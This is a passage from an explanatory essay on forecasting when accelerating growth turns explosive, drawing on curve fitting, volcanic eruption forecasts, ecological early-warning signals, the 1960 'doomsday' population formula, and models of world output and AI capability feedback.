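Measurement error alone could explain every miss between the curves and the data. The exponential's largest miss is smaller than the hyperbola's, even though the hyperbola produced the data. Their forecasts differ by only about a tenth for year 5, but threefold for year 9.

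If the next two years' figures are 20 and 25, even an exponential refitted to all seven figures misses one of them by 7%, so the analyst can reject it three years before the index reaches 100. This case is favourable because the feedback is strong and the errors are small. Weaker feedback bends the curve more gently, and larger errors hide the bend for longer.

The ceiling of the S-curve is even harder to estimate. The analyst could have chosen any ceiling above 40 and fitted the five figures about equally well. This is because early data contain plenty of information about the force that drives growth but almost none about the force that will stop it, as Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues explain in *Sigmoids behaving badly* (2021). In their example, the second force has no effect until the quantity reaches half its ceiling. Growth is exactly exponential until then, so even infinitely many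 perfect measurements from that period could not reveal the ceiling. *Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* (2021) also finds an extremely wide range of possible ceilings when the data stop around the middle of a logistic curve.

Fitted S-curves also tend to predict a slowdown too early. Sandberg and colleagues find that they usually put the turning point close to the present and the ceiling at about twice the current level. One forecast from July 2020 predicted that Covid-19 would peak that October, with 14.12 million infections in total, but by September 2021 the count was at least ten times higher. The ceiling in such a fit can be trusted only if the data already include the slowdown. This caution also applies to *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026), which fits an S-curve to measurements of AI systems that the research group METR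 had interpreted as exponential.

### The same problem at volcanoes

Volcanologists have to choose between the same curves, often with much more data. Small earthquakes often become more frequent before an eruption. In 1988 Barry Voight proposed an equation for this acceleration that has the same form as dy/dt = c·y^(1+ε), where y is the rate of earthquakes. When ε is positive, volcanologists often take the singularity date as the likely date of the eruption.

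Bell, Greenhough and colleagues (2011), in *Challenges for forecasting based on accelerating rates of earthquakes at volcanoes*, simulated 500 sequences of each kind and used a standard statistical criterion to pick the better-fitting curve. The pick was right 70% of the time with 20 earthquakes per sequence, 90% with 100, and 99% with 1,000. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

These sequences ran up to the singularity, and the fits used its true date. When Bell and colleagues ended a hyperbolic sequence 20 days early and treated that end as the eruption, the exponential model fitted slightly better. In real records, the hyperbolic model fitted better before the 1989 eruption of Etna, and the exponential model fitted better before the 1984 eruption of Mauna Loa. But the Mauna Loa sequence may also have been hyperbolic, with an eruption that began well before the singularity date. A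 good exponential fit is therefore weak evidence against hyperbolic growth whose singularity is still some way off.

The date of a transition remains quite uncertain even when the type of curve is known. *The limits of predictability of volcanic eruptions from accelerating rates of earthquakes* (2013) simulated 500-day sequences and forecast the eruption 25 days ahead. A tenth of the forecasts missed by more than 8 days when the exponent was known, and by more than 18 days when it had to be estimated.

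The fitting method also matters. If ε is 1, the reciprocal 1/y falls in a straight line and reaches zero at the singularity date, so a common shortcut is to plot 1/y and extend the line to zero. Bell, Naylor and colleagues (2011), in *Forecasting volcanic eruptions and other material failure phenomena*, found that this shortcut gives dates that are too early, because taking the reciprocal distorts the random errors. On the Etna data it routinely gave dates that had already passed. A fit that modelled the errors properly came closer to the true date.

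An alarm can work without a fitted curve, but it then has to trade missed events against false alarms. *Predictability of Volcano Eruption* tested a simple rule at Piton de la Fournaise, a volcano on Réunion, that raised an alarm whenever the daily number of earthquakes rose far enough. The rule could catch 65% of the eruptions with alarms active 20% of the time, but more than 90% of the alarms were false.

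### When improvements arrive at random

Li and colleagues study an AI feedback loop using a model simple enough to solve exactly. Capability grows through separate improvements, each of which multiplies it by the same factor. The wait for each improvement is random, like the wait for the next click of a Geiger counter, and the average wait gets shorter as capability grows. In their main illustration, ε is 0.39 and each improvement doubles capability, so each average wait is 76% as long as the one before.

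The explosion date in this model is the sum of infinitely many waits. If the first wait averages 4.5 months, the whole series averages 19 months. But any wait can be much shorter or longer than its average, so the date varies between runs of the model, with 90% of runs exploding between 9.7 and 31.9 months. An explosion is certain if ε is positive and impossible otherwise, so chance affects only the timing.

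As the date approaches, the forecast's uncertainty shrinks in absolute terms but stays the same relative to the time remaining. This is because each improvement is followed by another infinite series of waits, identical to the first except that all the averages are shorter by the same factor.

The time left therefore always has the same distribution when measured in current doubling times, where the doubling time is the average wait for the next doubling. It averages 4.22 doubling times, with a 5–95% range of about 2.1 to 7.1. The average is 19 months when the doubling time is 4.5 months and 4.2 months when it has fallen to one month, but the top of the range is still more than three times the bottom. Much of this uncertainty comes from the next few doublings, because the waits for the next three make up more than half of the expected time left.

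The forecast date also changes during a single run. It slips later each day that passes without an improvement and jumps earlier when one occurs. If the doubling time is 4.5 months, the next improvement moves the expected date 4.5 months earlier. An observer who saw the date slip for half a year might conclude that the danger was receding, even though the model's parameters had not changed.

The doubling time is a better guide than a calendar date for planning a response. Suppose a safety measure takes twelve months to prepare and must be ready before the explosion with 95% probability. The lower end of the range is 2.148 doubling times, so preparation has to start while the doubling time is at least 12/2.148, or about 5.6 months. At that point the explosion is nearly two years away on average. If preparation starts when the doubling time is 4.5 months, the chance of being ready falls to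 86%.

### How many improvements it takes to detect acceleration

Li and colleagues work out how soon an observer could tell an explosion from steady exponential progress. They make the test as easy as possible by assuming that the observer sees the exact moment of every improvement, knows how often improvements arrived at the start, and knows how much each would speed up the next if progress is accelerating. After a preset number of improvements, the observer decides once whether the waits between improvements have been getting shorter.

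The answer depends on the acceleration per improvement, ℓ = ε·log(1 + h), where h is the proportional gain from each improvement (1 for a doubling). This is the amount that each improvement adds to the logarithm of the arrival rate. When ℓ is small, the number of improvements needed to keep both kinds of error at 5% is about:

n = 3.19·ℓ^(−2/3)

If ℓ is eight times smaller, the observer needs four times as many improvements, because the number needed scales as ℓ^(−2/3). After k improvements, the logarithm of the arrival rate has shifted by kℓ, and the next wait provides evidence roughly proportional to the square of that shift, k²ℓ². The total over n waits is proportional to ℓ²n³. A reliable verdict needs a fixed amount of evidence, so n³ must be proportional to 1/ℓ², which gives the power of −2/3. Later waits provide far more evidence than early ones, so the first few years of a record contain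 little of it.

Small improvements require more observations than large ones but allow much earlier detection. The table keeps ε at 0.39 and gives every case the same initial growth rate, measured as the average rise in the logarithm of capability:

| Gain from each improvement | Expected months to explosion (5–95% range) | Improvements needed | Expected months left at detection | Share of the initial expected time |
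|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16.7 (15.5–17.9) | 130 | 10.1 | 60% |
| 10% | 17.0 (13.4–21.0) | 30 | 5.6 | 33% |
| 100% (doubling) | 19.0 (9.7–31.9) | 9 | 1.7 | 9% |
| 900% (tenfold) | 25.2 (6.9–57.0) | 5 | 0.3 | 1% |

When each improvement adds 1% to capability, the observer needs 130 improvements to tell acceleration from steady growth. These take 6.6 months on average, and by then capability has grown less than fourfold. If each improvement doubles capability, the observer needs nine, which take 17.3 months. Capability has then grown 512-fold, improvements are arriving about eleven times as fast as at the start, and the time left before the transition has a 5–95% range of 0.85 to 2.8 months. The feedback exponent is the same in both cases, but many small steps average out the luck in individual waits, so the acceleration shows up sooner and the date of the transition is more predictable.

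Real observers would do worse. If they didn't know the initial arrival rate, they would need about 1.6 times as many improvements when ℓ is small, according to a calculation that Li and colleagues have not fully proved. If they also didn't know ℓ, and it could be arbitrarily small, no fixed number of improvements would be enough. An observer who repeats the test after every improvement also has more chances to raise a false alarm, so they would need a stricter standard of evidence than the table assumes.

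### Why the expected wait can be infinite

Now suppose the observer doesn't know ε, which could be positive but very close to zero. The average time to the explosion is then infinite, even if the observer is sure that ε is positive, which means the explosion will eventually come.

The time left on a smooth hyperbola is 1/(ε·g), so halving ε doubles the wait. Suppose every value of ε between 0 and 0.4 is equally likely. The chance that ε lies between 0.2 and 0.4 is one half, between 0.1 and 0.2 one quarter, between 0.05 and 0.1 one eighth, and so on. Each range is half as likely as the one before but has waits twice as long, so each adds the same amount to the average wait. Because there are infinitely many ranges, the average wait is infinite.

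A typical wait can still be short. Li and colleagues illustrate this with a published estimate that puts ε between roughly −0.28 and 1.1 with 90% probability. They turn that range into a full distribution, which gives a 74% chance that ε is positive. If ε is positive, the median wait is 17.3 months, with a 15% chance of waiting more than five years and a 7% chance of more than ten. A forecast for a process like this should give the median and the range, because a few extremely long waits dominate the average.

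These dates are not forecasts of real AI progress. The model leaves out computing power and data, allows no setbacks, and keeps ε constant. A fixed delay before each improvement takes effect would remove the singularity, as in Ord's analysis of generation time.

The results depend heavily on the size of a typical improvement, which no one can measure directly. Outsiders see publications and product releases instead of improvements. Li and colleagues point to the 722 mathematical manuscripts by an AI system that OpenAI released in October 2026. Many were variations on the same result, so the manuscripts fell into 372 families, and OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts a day later because of a sign error. An observer would have to decide how many improvements such a release contains before applying any test. The table is best read as an upper limit on how well someone could detect acceleration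 from arrival times alone. Inside information about how a laboratory does its research could reveal acceleration sooner.

### Warning signals from ecology

Ecologists look for a different kind of warning that requires no growth curve. A lake can stay clear for years while pollution builds up and then suddenly turn murky. The water may look much the same until shortly before this tipping point, but the lake's response to small disturbances changes. *Early-warning signals for critical transitions* (Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues, 2009) describes the theory. The lake is like a ball in a bowl that is gradually getting shallower. As the bowl flattens, the ball takes longer to roll back after each nudge, an effect called critical slowing down. The ball also wanders further from the centre, because new nudges arrive before the old ones have worn off.

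In the simplest model, a fraction a of each deviation survives until the next measurement, when a new random shock arrives. The variance of the deviations is then σ²/(1 − a²), where σ² is the variance of the shocks. If a rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the variance roughly quadruples even though the shocks are no larger. Successive measurements also resemble each other more. An observer can look for both signs of slowing down in ordinary records, without disturbing the system.

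*Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (2011) tested these signals in a whole lake. The researchers added predatory fish over three years to destabilise its food web, and monitored a neighbouring lake for comparison. Warning signals appeared more than a year before the food web had finished changing.

Early warning signals are not always reliable. *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (2026) found no usable warning of honey bee colony collapse. *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (2026) shows that in systems with several interacting variables, the usual signals may appear only very close to the tipping point. Boettiger, Ross and Hastings (2013), in *Early warning signals*, note that some systems shift abruptly without first slowing down, while others slow down and never shift.

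*Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (2012) simulated populations that were not approaching a tipping point and selected those that had collapsed by chance. The records of these populations could show the same patterns as those of populations that were approaching one. A researcher who studies only historical collapses may therefore find warning signals that would not have predicted them.

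A more basic problem is that the signals depend on a force that pulls the system back after a shock, and a growing quantity often has no such force. On an exponential, a shock that raises the index by 1% leaves it 1% above its old path for good. On the worked hyperbola, the gap widens from 1% at the start to 2% when the old path reaches 20 and 11% when it reaches 100. The index doesn't return to its old path in either case, so there is no recovery that could slow down. The widening gap is a sign of positive ε, but in a short record it is as hard to see as the bend in the curve.

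The signals might still apply to a growth rate that some force holds steady. Suppose an economy returns to 2% growth after every boom and slump. If that force weakened before a shift to much faster growth, booms and slumps should become longer and larger. Detecting this would take a long record, and Scheffer and colleagues note that a sudden outside change can tip a system without any gradual approach. The signals would therefore not appear before an invention that abruptly raised the growth rate. They would also not appear before an index climbed smoothly past 100, even if the consequences were large, because nothing in the index becomes unstable at that point.

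## Hyperbolas fitted to world population and output

The 1960 population forecast has reached its singularity date, Friday 13 November 2026, so we can now see when it began to fail and which figures showed the failure first.

### The 1960 formula

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, wanted to describe how the number of people on Earth had grown since the time of Christ. All three worked in electrical engineering at the University of Illinois. Biologists usually describe a crowded population with the logistic curve, on which growth slows as animals compete for food and space. The authors argued that people can do the opposite because they communicate. They form coalitions against a hostile environment, and a larger coalition copes better, until the whole species resembles one player in a game against nature. So the authors let the growth rate rise with the number of people,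 N:

growth rate of N = a·N^(1/k)

This is hyperbolic growth with a feedback exponent of 1/k. The constants a and k and the singularity date, called "doomsday" in the paper, must be estimated from data.

They collected 24 estimates of world population, from the year 0 almost to 1960, and left out any that seemed to copy another. The best fit was:

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where t is the year. The estimates typically lie about 7% from the curve. The feedback exponent is about 1.01, so each doubling takes about half of the time left, as in the worked index with ε = 1. The growth rate is 0.99 divided by the number of years left, which gives 1.5% in 1960 and almost 10% by late 2016.

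"Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" claims that, with the population figures of their own times, Charlemagne could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. It puts its own uncertainty at about ten years, because it extrapolates only 4% beyond the last observation. But that 4% is a share of calendar time, and on the fitted curve the population doubles about five times in the two thousand years of data and infinitely many times in the 66 years of forecast.

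The exact day was a joke. The fitted date has an error of ±5.5 years, and 13 November was von Foerster's birthday, as the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*. Von Foerster and his colleagues also ran the formula backwards to find "Adam", the date when the population was one, and got 200 billion years ago, long before the universe began. TIME's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960) reported that von Foerster did not expect an infinite population and was using the equation to draw attention to the danger of a population growing ever faster. His remedy was a "peoplo-stat", a control on births that would hold the population steady. In 1960 that meant cutting the birth rate by about half, to just over two children per family. MacEachern (2026), in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, describes the sensation the paper caused in newspapers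 and magazines around the world.

### How the forecast turned out

The table compares the formula with two simpler forecasts that anyone could have made in 1960. The exponential forecast assumes that population keeps growing at 1.8% a year, its average rate in the 1950s. The linear forecast assumes that it keeps growing by 50 million people a year, also the 1950s average.

| World population, billions | 1975 | 1990 | 1999 | 2020 |
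|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual | 4.1 | 5.3 | 6.0 | 7.8 |
| 1960 formula | 3.6 | 5.0 | 6.6 | 27 |
| Exponential from 1960 | 4.0 | 5.2 | 6.1 | 9.0 |
| Linear from 1960 | 3.8 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 6.0 |

The exponential is closest at all four dates. The comparison slightly disadvantages the formula, which was already 8% too low in 1960, while the other two start from the actual population. Still, the formula was fairly accurate for thirty years, and its errors were, unexpectedly, underestimates.

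Umpleby's *Papers on World Population* lists two follow-ups in *Science*: James Serrin's "Is Doomsday on Target?" (July 1975) and Umpleby's own "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" (September 1987). Both titles fit the figures, since the population was about 13% above the formula in 1975 and about 7% above it in 1987, at roughly 5.0 billion against 4.7 billion. Cohen (1992), in *How Many People Can Earth Hold?*, gave 5.5 billion for late 1992, still about 1% above the formula. When Discover published *End of the Population Explosion?* in 1997, the population was 5.8 billion, below the formula's 6.2 billion. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, likewise finds that the formula held until the 1990s.

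The growth rate had dropped below the formula's about twenty years before the level did:

| Average growth per year | 1950s | 1960s | 1970s | 1980s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual | 1.8% | 2.0% | 1.86% | 1.8% |
| 1960 formula | 1.4% | 1.6% | 1.92% | 2.4% |

When Umpleby's 1987 article appeared, world population was above the hyperbola's prediction, but keeping up with the curve required growth of 2.5% a year, and growth had been slowing since 1968. The lead built up in the 1950s and 1960s took two decades to disappear. On a hyperbola, the growth rate gives the earliest warning of a coming explosion, and in this case its decline was the earliest sign that the explosion would not happen.

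The forecast is wrong even allowing for its stated error of ±5.5 years. Moving the singularity to the late end of that range, with the other constants unchanged, gives 33 billion people in November 2026, about four times the real number. By the end of 2022, the original formula also required faster growth than is biologically possible. Women of childbearing age make up roughly a quarter of the world's population, so even if every one of them had a baby every year, the population would grow by only about 25% a year.

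Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, fitted population estimates from 10,000 BCE to 2023 and found that a simple hyperbola fits only from about 1700 to 2000, a much shorter period than in earlier fits. The singularity date for this hyperbola is 2030. Growth was roughly exponential until 3000 BCE, with the population taking some 2,800 years to grow 2.7-fold, and then accelerated slowly. It sped up sharply around 1700, which Yakovenko attributes to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels.

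After 2000 the population falls below that curve, so Yakovenko replaces the singularity with a peak of 8.23 billion people in 2030. That peak already looks too low. The data end at 8.06 billion in 2023, and at recent growth of about 1% a year the population would pass 8.23 billion in just over two years.

### More people, more ideas

Von Foerster and his co-authors assumed that larger populations grow faster and gave only a loose reason. The economist Michael Kremer supplied a mechanism. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, started from a simple account of farming, in which output depends on the level of technology, A, and the number of people, p, working a fixed amount of land:

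output = A·p^α

α is less than 1 because each extra worker on the same land adds less output than the last. Output per person, A·p^(α−1), therefore falls as the population grows.

The next step is Thomas Malthus's argument that when output per person rises above subsistence, more children survive and the population grows until output per person falls back to subsistence. Better technology therefore increases the population without permanently raising living standards. If α is two-thirds, a 1% improvement in technology supports about 3% more people.

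The last step concerns where technology comes from. Kremer assumed that each person has the same chance of inventing something, however many others there are. An invention costs no more to make when a million people use it than when ten do, so a larger population gets more inventions and everyone can use them all. The growth rate of technology is then q·p, where q is research productivity per person. Putting the steps together:

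growth rate of p = q·p/(1 − α)

The growth rate is proportional to population, so the feedback exponent is exactly 1. Growth is still hyperbolic if ideas become harder to find, but the feedback is weaker. If each invention adds a fixed amount to A instead of a fixed percentage, the growth rate is proportional to p^α, and the feedback exponent is about two-thirds.

Kremer tested the prediction on population estimates going back a million years. Over 37 intervals, the annual growth rate rose by about 0.52 percentage points for each additional billion people, and growth was near zero when population was near zero. Applying that slope to the 1960 population of 3.02 billion gives a singularity date of 2023, close to the 1960 paper's. When Kremer let the feedback exponent vary, he got values from 0.91 to 1.43, depending on how he weighted the intervals and whether he ended the data in 1960 or 1980.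 Assuming 1.6% growth in 1960, changing only the exponent moves the date from about 2030 at 0.91 to about 2004 at 1.43.

The early figures are rough. Those before 200 BCE come from archaeology and anthropology, and Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, who compiled most of the series, admitted that they occasionally made up a number. Kremer pointed out that random errors should hide the pattern, because an estimate that is too low makes the growth that follows look too fast. Systematic errors are more worrying, and the researcher Ben Garfinkel doubts that the ancient data can support such fits.

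### Five isolated regions

Kremer's other test compares regions that were isolated from one another, so it doesn't depend on the timing of growth in the distant past. At the end of the last ice age, around 10,000 BCE, rising seas covered the land bridges between several parts of the world. People in each region then had only their own inventions until Europeans arrived thousands of years later. If more people produce more ideas, the regions with the most land, and so the most people at the start, should have made the most technological progress.

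| Region | Land area (million km²) | People per km² around 1500 |
|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.018–0.074 |
| Flinders Island | 0.0007 | 0 |

The regions ranked in the same order by technology as by land area. The Americas had cities, farming and elaborate calendars. Mainland Australians were hunter-gatherers with boomerangs and polished stone tools. Tasmanians had neither, and had lost the ability to make bone tools. The last inhabitants of Flinders Island died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. Kremer calculated that if technology were unrelated to population, the chance of all five regions falling in this order would be 1 in 120.

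The ranking is good evidence that size matters, though five regions are a small sample, and larger landmasses also have more kinds of plants and animals to domesticate. The exact equation fits less well. When Kremer set q to match the Old World, the model predicted 0.056 people per km² in the Americas, about a sixth of the actual density. The fit also required a value of q/(1 − α) about six times as high as the one from the long population record. So the test supports a feedback loop between people and ideas, but not a particular value for the feedback exponent, which a singularity date depends on.

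### How falling birth rates broke the loop

The loop works only if the population responds to every gain in output, and people can multiply only so fast. In a fuller version of his model, Kremer let the population take time to adjust. While the population is small, technology improves slowly and births keep up. As it grows, technology improves faster, births start to lag, and income per person rises. Higher income at first leads to more surviving children, but past some point it leads to fewer, because parents' time becomes more valuable and children need more schooling. Population growth then slows even as technology keeps improving.

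This shift from high birth and death rates to low ones is the demographic transition. In a report on explosive growth for the funder Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson dates it to about 1880 in the countries at the technological frontier. Before then, more ideas led to more output, more output led to more people, and more people led to more ideas. Afterwards, richer families had fewer children, so more output no longer led to more people. Davidson finds that income per person at the frontier has grown steadily at about 2% a year since about 1900, as one would expect if the loss of this feedback had ended the acceleration.

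World population growth took much longer to begin slowing. Its rate peaked at 2.1% in 1968, because medicine, sanitation and better food supplies had cut death rates across poorer countries while birth rates there were still high. This also explains why the population exceeded the 1960 formula's predictions. Death rates usually fall before birth rates in a demographic transition, so much of the apparent surge beyond the hyperbola came from the first half of the same transition that later slowed growth.

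The writer Scott Alexander extends the explanation to the economy. He argues that world output accelerated because a growing economy fed more people, some of whom became inventors. In his account, the acceleration stopped around 1960 because a modern economy turns much of its surplus into machines instead, and a tractor can replace farm workers without adding to the supply of ideas. Alexander and Davidson both add that machines able to do research would restore the feedback, since money could then buy researchers.

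The broken loop can't fully explain the trend in output, however. Davidson notes that the number of researchers has grown exponentially for about 80 years while the growth rate of income per person has stayed flat. If growth depended on the number of researchers as simply as Kremer's first equation assumes, it should have accelerated even without a surge in births. The most likely reason it didn't is that ideas have become harder to find.

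### World output with random shocks

Population figures leave out what changed most after 1800, output per person. David Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), also written for Open Philanthropy, fits a hyperbola to gross world product instead. The series starts at $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE, based on 4 million people each producing $400 a year, a standard figure for bare subsistence. It ends at about $74 trillion in 2019.

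Roodman uses a worked example to show how ordinary growth theory can produce a hyperbola. An economy has one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output per year. Over a generation, investment adds one unit to each input, doubling all four. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to four units. The next generation can invest four times as much, which triples each input from two units to six and raises output ninefold, to 36. Robert Solow's standard model avoids this acceleration because labour and technology grow at rates set outside the model, so extra output can't speed them up.

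A smooth curve can't represent events like the Black Death or the fall of Rome, so Roodman added random shocks whose effects carry forward. Each run of the model produces an alternative history. In one of twenty sample runs, growth explodes by 3000 BCE, while in others it still hasn't by 5000 CE. The median explosion year is 1527 for runs that start in 10,000 BCE, and 2047 for runs that start from actual output in 2019, with a 95% range of 16 years either side of 2047.

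That range is too narrow because it accounts for chance and the uncertainty in fitting the model's constants, but not for the possibility that the model has the wrong form. The same calculation puts the probability that growth never explodes at 1 in 10⁶⁹, so the model gives essentially no weight to a lasting change such as the demographic transition.

Roodman also tested the model on past data. He fitted it to the data up to 1700 and ran it forward many times to 1820. Actual output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the runs. Even after he added the 1820 figure, output in 1870 was above the 90th percentile of the new runs, and the same happened for 1913. If the model were right, three such results in a row would happen about once in a thousand times. Since 1990, all four data points have been surprisingly low. The curve fits thousands of years of data well on average, but it underestimated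 growth throughout the nineteenth century and has overestimated it in the past few decades.

The recent shortfall hardly shows in the level of output. Roodman's smooth trend line reaches $500 trillion ten years before 2047 and $30.7 quadrillion one year before. A tenfold cut in the time left thus raises output about 61-fold, which means that output varies as the time left to the power −1.79. From this it is easy to work out the line's values for 2019, when 28 years were left:

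| World economy in 2019 | Roodman's line | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Output | $79 trillion | $74 trillion |
| Growth per year | 6.4% | about 3.7% |

The growth rate on the line is 1.79/28, or 6.4%. The actual growth rate is the average since 2000, a period in which output doubled. Output was only 7% below the line, but its growth rate was little more than half the line's. Similarly, the world's population in the 1980s still seemed to fit in level but not in growth rate.

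The gap in levels then widens quickly. By the start of 2027 the line reaches $145 trillion, nearly twice the 2019 figure, whereas growth at the 2000–2019 pace would have raised output by only about a third.

### Doubling times since the year 0

In 2017, the AI researcher Paul Christiano presented the same history as a list of how long each doubling of world output took. He used a later version of the estimates that DeLong (1998) built on Kremer's population figures.

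| Doubling ended in | 1000 | 1570 | 1765 | 1860 | 1900 | 1940 | 1960 | 1975 | 1995 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years it took (rounded) | 1,000 | 600 | 200 | 100 | 40 | 40 | 20 | 15 | 20 |

Christiano bet that doubling times would eventually start shortening again. His example was a 20-year doubling ending in 2025, followed by doublings of ten years, five years, two years, one year and six months, the last ending in mid-2043. He said he had little idea whether the fast part would start in 2025, 2045 or 2075.

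On this schedule, people would have little warning. A doubling in ten years means growth of about 7% a year, which would be extraordinary for the world but has been common in individual countries catching up with richer ones. The next doubling would require 15% a year and end in 2040. About three and a half years later, output would be doubling every six months. In the version that starts in 2025, world growth should already be about twice its recent pace.

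Critics of the forecast reply that growth has been slowing since the 1960s. Output doubled in the fifteen years to 1975, growing by an average of 4.7% a year. It has doubled about twice since then, which on Roodman's line should have more than doubled the growth rate, but the rate fell to 3.7%. Growth continues to slow in some standard economic projections to 2050.

Christiano argues that forty years of slowing growth, though long for a person, is short when history is measured in doublings, and that earlier slowdowns ended. The doubling that ended in 1940 took as long as the one before it, and the next took half as long. But plagues, wars and collapsing states usually caused the earlier slowdowns, and growth sped up again once these had passed. Kremer points out that population growth in recent decades has fallen below the trend because people became richer. Further economic growth will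 not reverse that, so a return to acceleration would need some new way of turning output into ideas.

### How far the fits can date a change

These studies are less independent than they look. For most of history, people lived near subsistence, so estimates of output before 1800 are mainly estimates of population multiplied by a near-constant income. The population figures themselves come largely from the same few compilers. Agreement between a hyperbola for people and a hyperbola for output is therefore one finding, not two. What it does establish is that growth rates have risen enormously as the world has become larger, from less than 0.1% a year in ancient times to several per cent in the twentieth century. No single exponential can match that. (A series of exponentials can, as the economist Robin Hanson has proposed.)

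The predicted date of the singularity depends on the period used for the fit. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* extrapolates a hyperbola from different eras of DeLong's data. Growth between the years 0 and 500 points to a singularity somewhere from 1700 to 2000, growth between 500 and 1000 to about 2100, and growth between 1300 and 1950 to the late twentieth century. Someone in Charlemagne's time might have predicted the date to within 300 years. But on Yakovenko's reading of the population data, the curve that fits everything up to 1700 has its singularity in 3130, so an analyst in 1700 would have expected another fourteen centuries of gradual acceleration.

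Better data do not determine the singularity date until very late. Yakovenko describes work by Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette, who had population figures up to 2000. They tried singularity dates of 2030, 2040 and 2050, and each fit the record acceptably with a slight adjustment to the exponent. By then the population growth rate had been falling for three decades, and no singularity date was right.

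Charts can hide the problem, because plotting history against the time left until the singularity requires choosing an end date first. Both the 1960 paper and Roodman's study plot history this way, on a logarithmic axis that turns a hyperbola into a straight line. Alexander's chart of doubling times counts back from 2020 and shows the trend breaking off around 1960. When a reader replotted the points with 2050 or 2100 as the end date, the most recent ones moved much closer to a straight line.

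The predicted date also depends on whether a forecaster starts from the level of output or its growth rate. Roodman's line has a feedback exponent of 1/1.79, or about 0.56. If acceleration with that exponent had resumed in 2019 from the actual growth rate of 3.7%, the singularity would move from 2047 to about 2068, outside Roodman's 95% range. If acceleration resumes later, the singularity also comes later, and the fit doesn't predict when acceleration will resume.

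Davidson weights the two conflicting trends according to how far ahead he is forecasting. For the next few years, he puts more trust in the steady growth of the past century, because the data are recent and good. For the rest of the century, he gives more weight to the long acceleration, and concludes that growth above 30% a year by 2100 is plausible but far from certain. This seems a fair use of the evidence, because the long record is a good reason to doubt that growth must stay at 3%, but gives little reason to expect a change in any particular decade.

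For the population forecast, birth rates were a better source of information on timing than the world total. In 1960 the total was still accelerating, and no curve fitted to it could have shown that the acceleration would end in eight years. But birth rates in the richest countries had been falling for about eighty years, which was direct evidence that the link between output and population could break. This decline was not visible in the world total because death rates elsewhere were falling at the same time.

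## The farming and industrial transitions as changes of growth rate

In a hyperbolic model, the arrivals of farming and industry are small bumps in one long acceleration. Many historians instead describe a few long periods of roughly steady growth, separated by two short transitions to a much faster pace. Growth is far faster today than in ancient times in both accounts, but they differ on how the growth rate changed in between, and so on what people could see shortly before a transition.

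### Hanson's growth modes

Robin Hanson turned the historians' version into a formula in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000). He started from DeLong's estimates of world output, but for the time before 10,000 BCE he replaced them with newer population estimates, which put about 10,000 people on Earth two million years ago. The resulting series has 54 data points.

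The simplest version of the model adds up several exponentials:

output = a₁·e^(g₁·t) + a₂·e^(g₂·t) + …

Hanson calls each exponential term in the sum a growth mode. Each mode grows at its own constant rate, and a new economy grows alongside the old one without affecting it. The slower mode makes up nearly all of the total at first, but the faster one eventually overtakes it. The sum of four modes differs from the data by 1.8% on average, while the best-fitting simple hyperbola differs by 10% and reaches infinity in 2004.

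One of the four modes is hard to interpret. It doubles every 58 years and is the largest from 1730 to 1903. Hanson suspected that the fit needed it only because the shift from farming to industry was slower than a plain sum allows. He therefore tried a more flexible formula, which economists call constant elasticity of substitution, to combine an old mode x with a new mode y:

C = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

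If a is 1, C is the sum of the two modes. If a is very large, C is the larger of the two, so the switch is instant. If a is close to zero, the switch is very slow. The speed depends on a because C grows at the average of the two modes' growth rates, weighted by x^a and y^a. When the new mode is a thousandth the size of the old one, its weight is 0.1% if a is 1, but 34% if a is 0.094.

The flexible version needs only three modes and has an average error of 1.7%:

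| Mode | Doubling time | Became the largest mode | Value of a for the transition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BCE | – |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BCE | 2.4 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | 0.094 |

On this fit, the change to farming was sharp and the change to industry was gradual. Hanson attributes the difference to how the modes interacted. Farming displaced hunting because the two competed for the same land and labour. Farming and industry helped each other, because better farming freed workers for industry and industrial technology improved farming.

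The surprisingly late date of 2020 for industry follows from the low value of a. Industry's weight in the growth rate takes more than 400 years to rise from 10% to 90%, and 2020 is the midpoint. The formula therefore predicts growth of about 5.5% that year, halfway between farming's 0.08% and industry's 11%, and still rising. Actual world growth averaged about 3.7% between 2000 and 2019. The hyperbolic model also overestimates recent growth, so the slowdown since the 1960s doesn't clearly favour this version of Hanson's model.

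### Why the total hides a new mode

In a plain sum, the growth rate of the whole economy is the average of its parts' growth rates, weighted by their size. A tiny part has almost no effect, however fast it grows. Suppose an economy grows 3% a year, except for one new sector that doubles every year and starts as a hundred-thousandth of the total:

| Year | 0 | 5 | 10 | 12 | 15 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
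| New sector's share of the economy | 0.001% | 0.03% | 0.8% | 2.8% | 17% | 85% |
| Growth of the whole economy over the next year | 3.0% | 3.0% | 3.7% | 5.7% | 20% | 86% |

After ten years of doubling, the new sector has raised the economy's growth rate by less than one percentage point, which an ordinary boom could also do. Five years later the economy is growing 20% a year. Each sector grows at a constant rate, so the acceleration comes entirely from the new sector's rising share of the economy.

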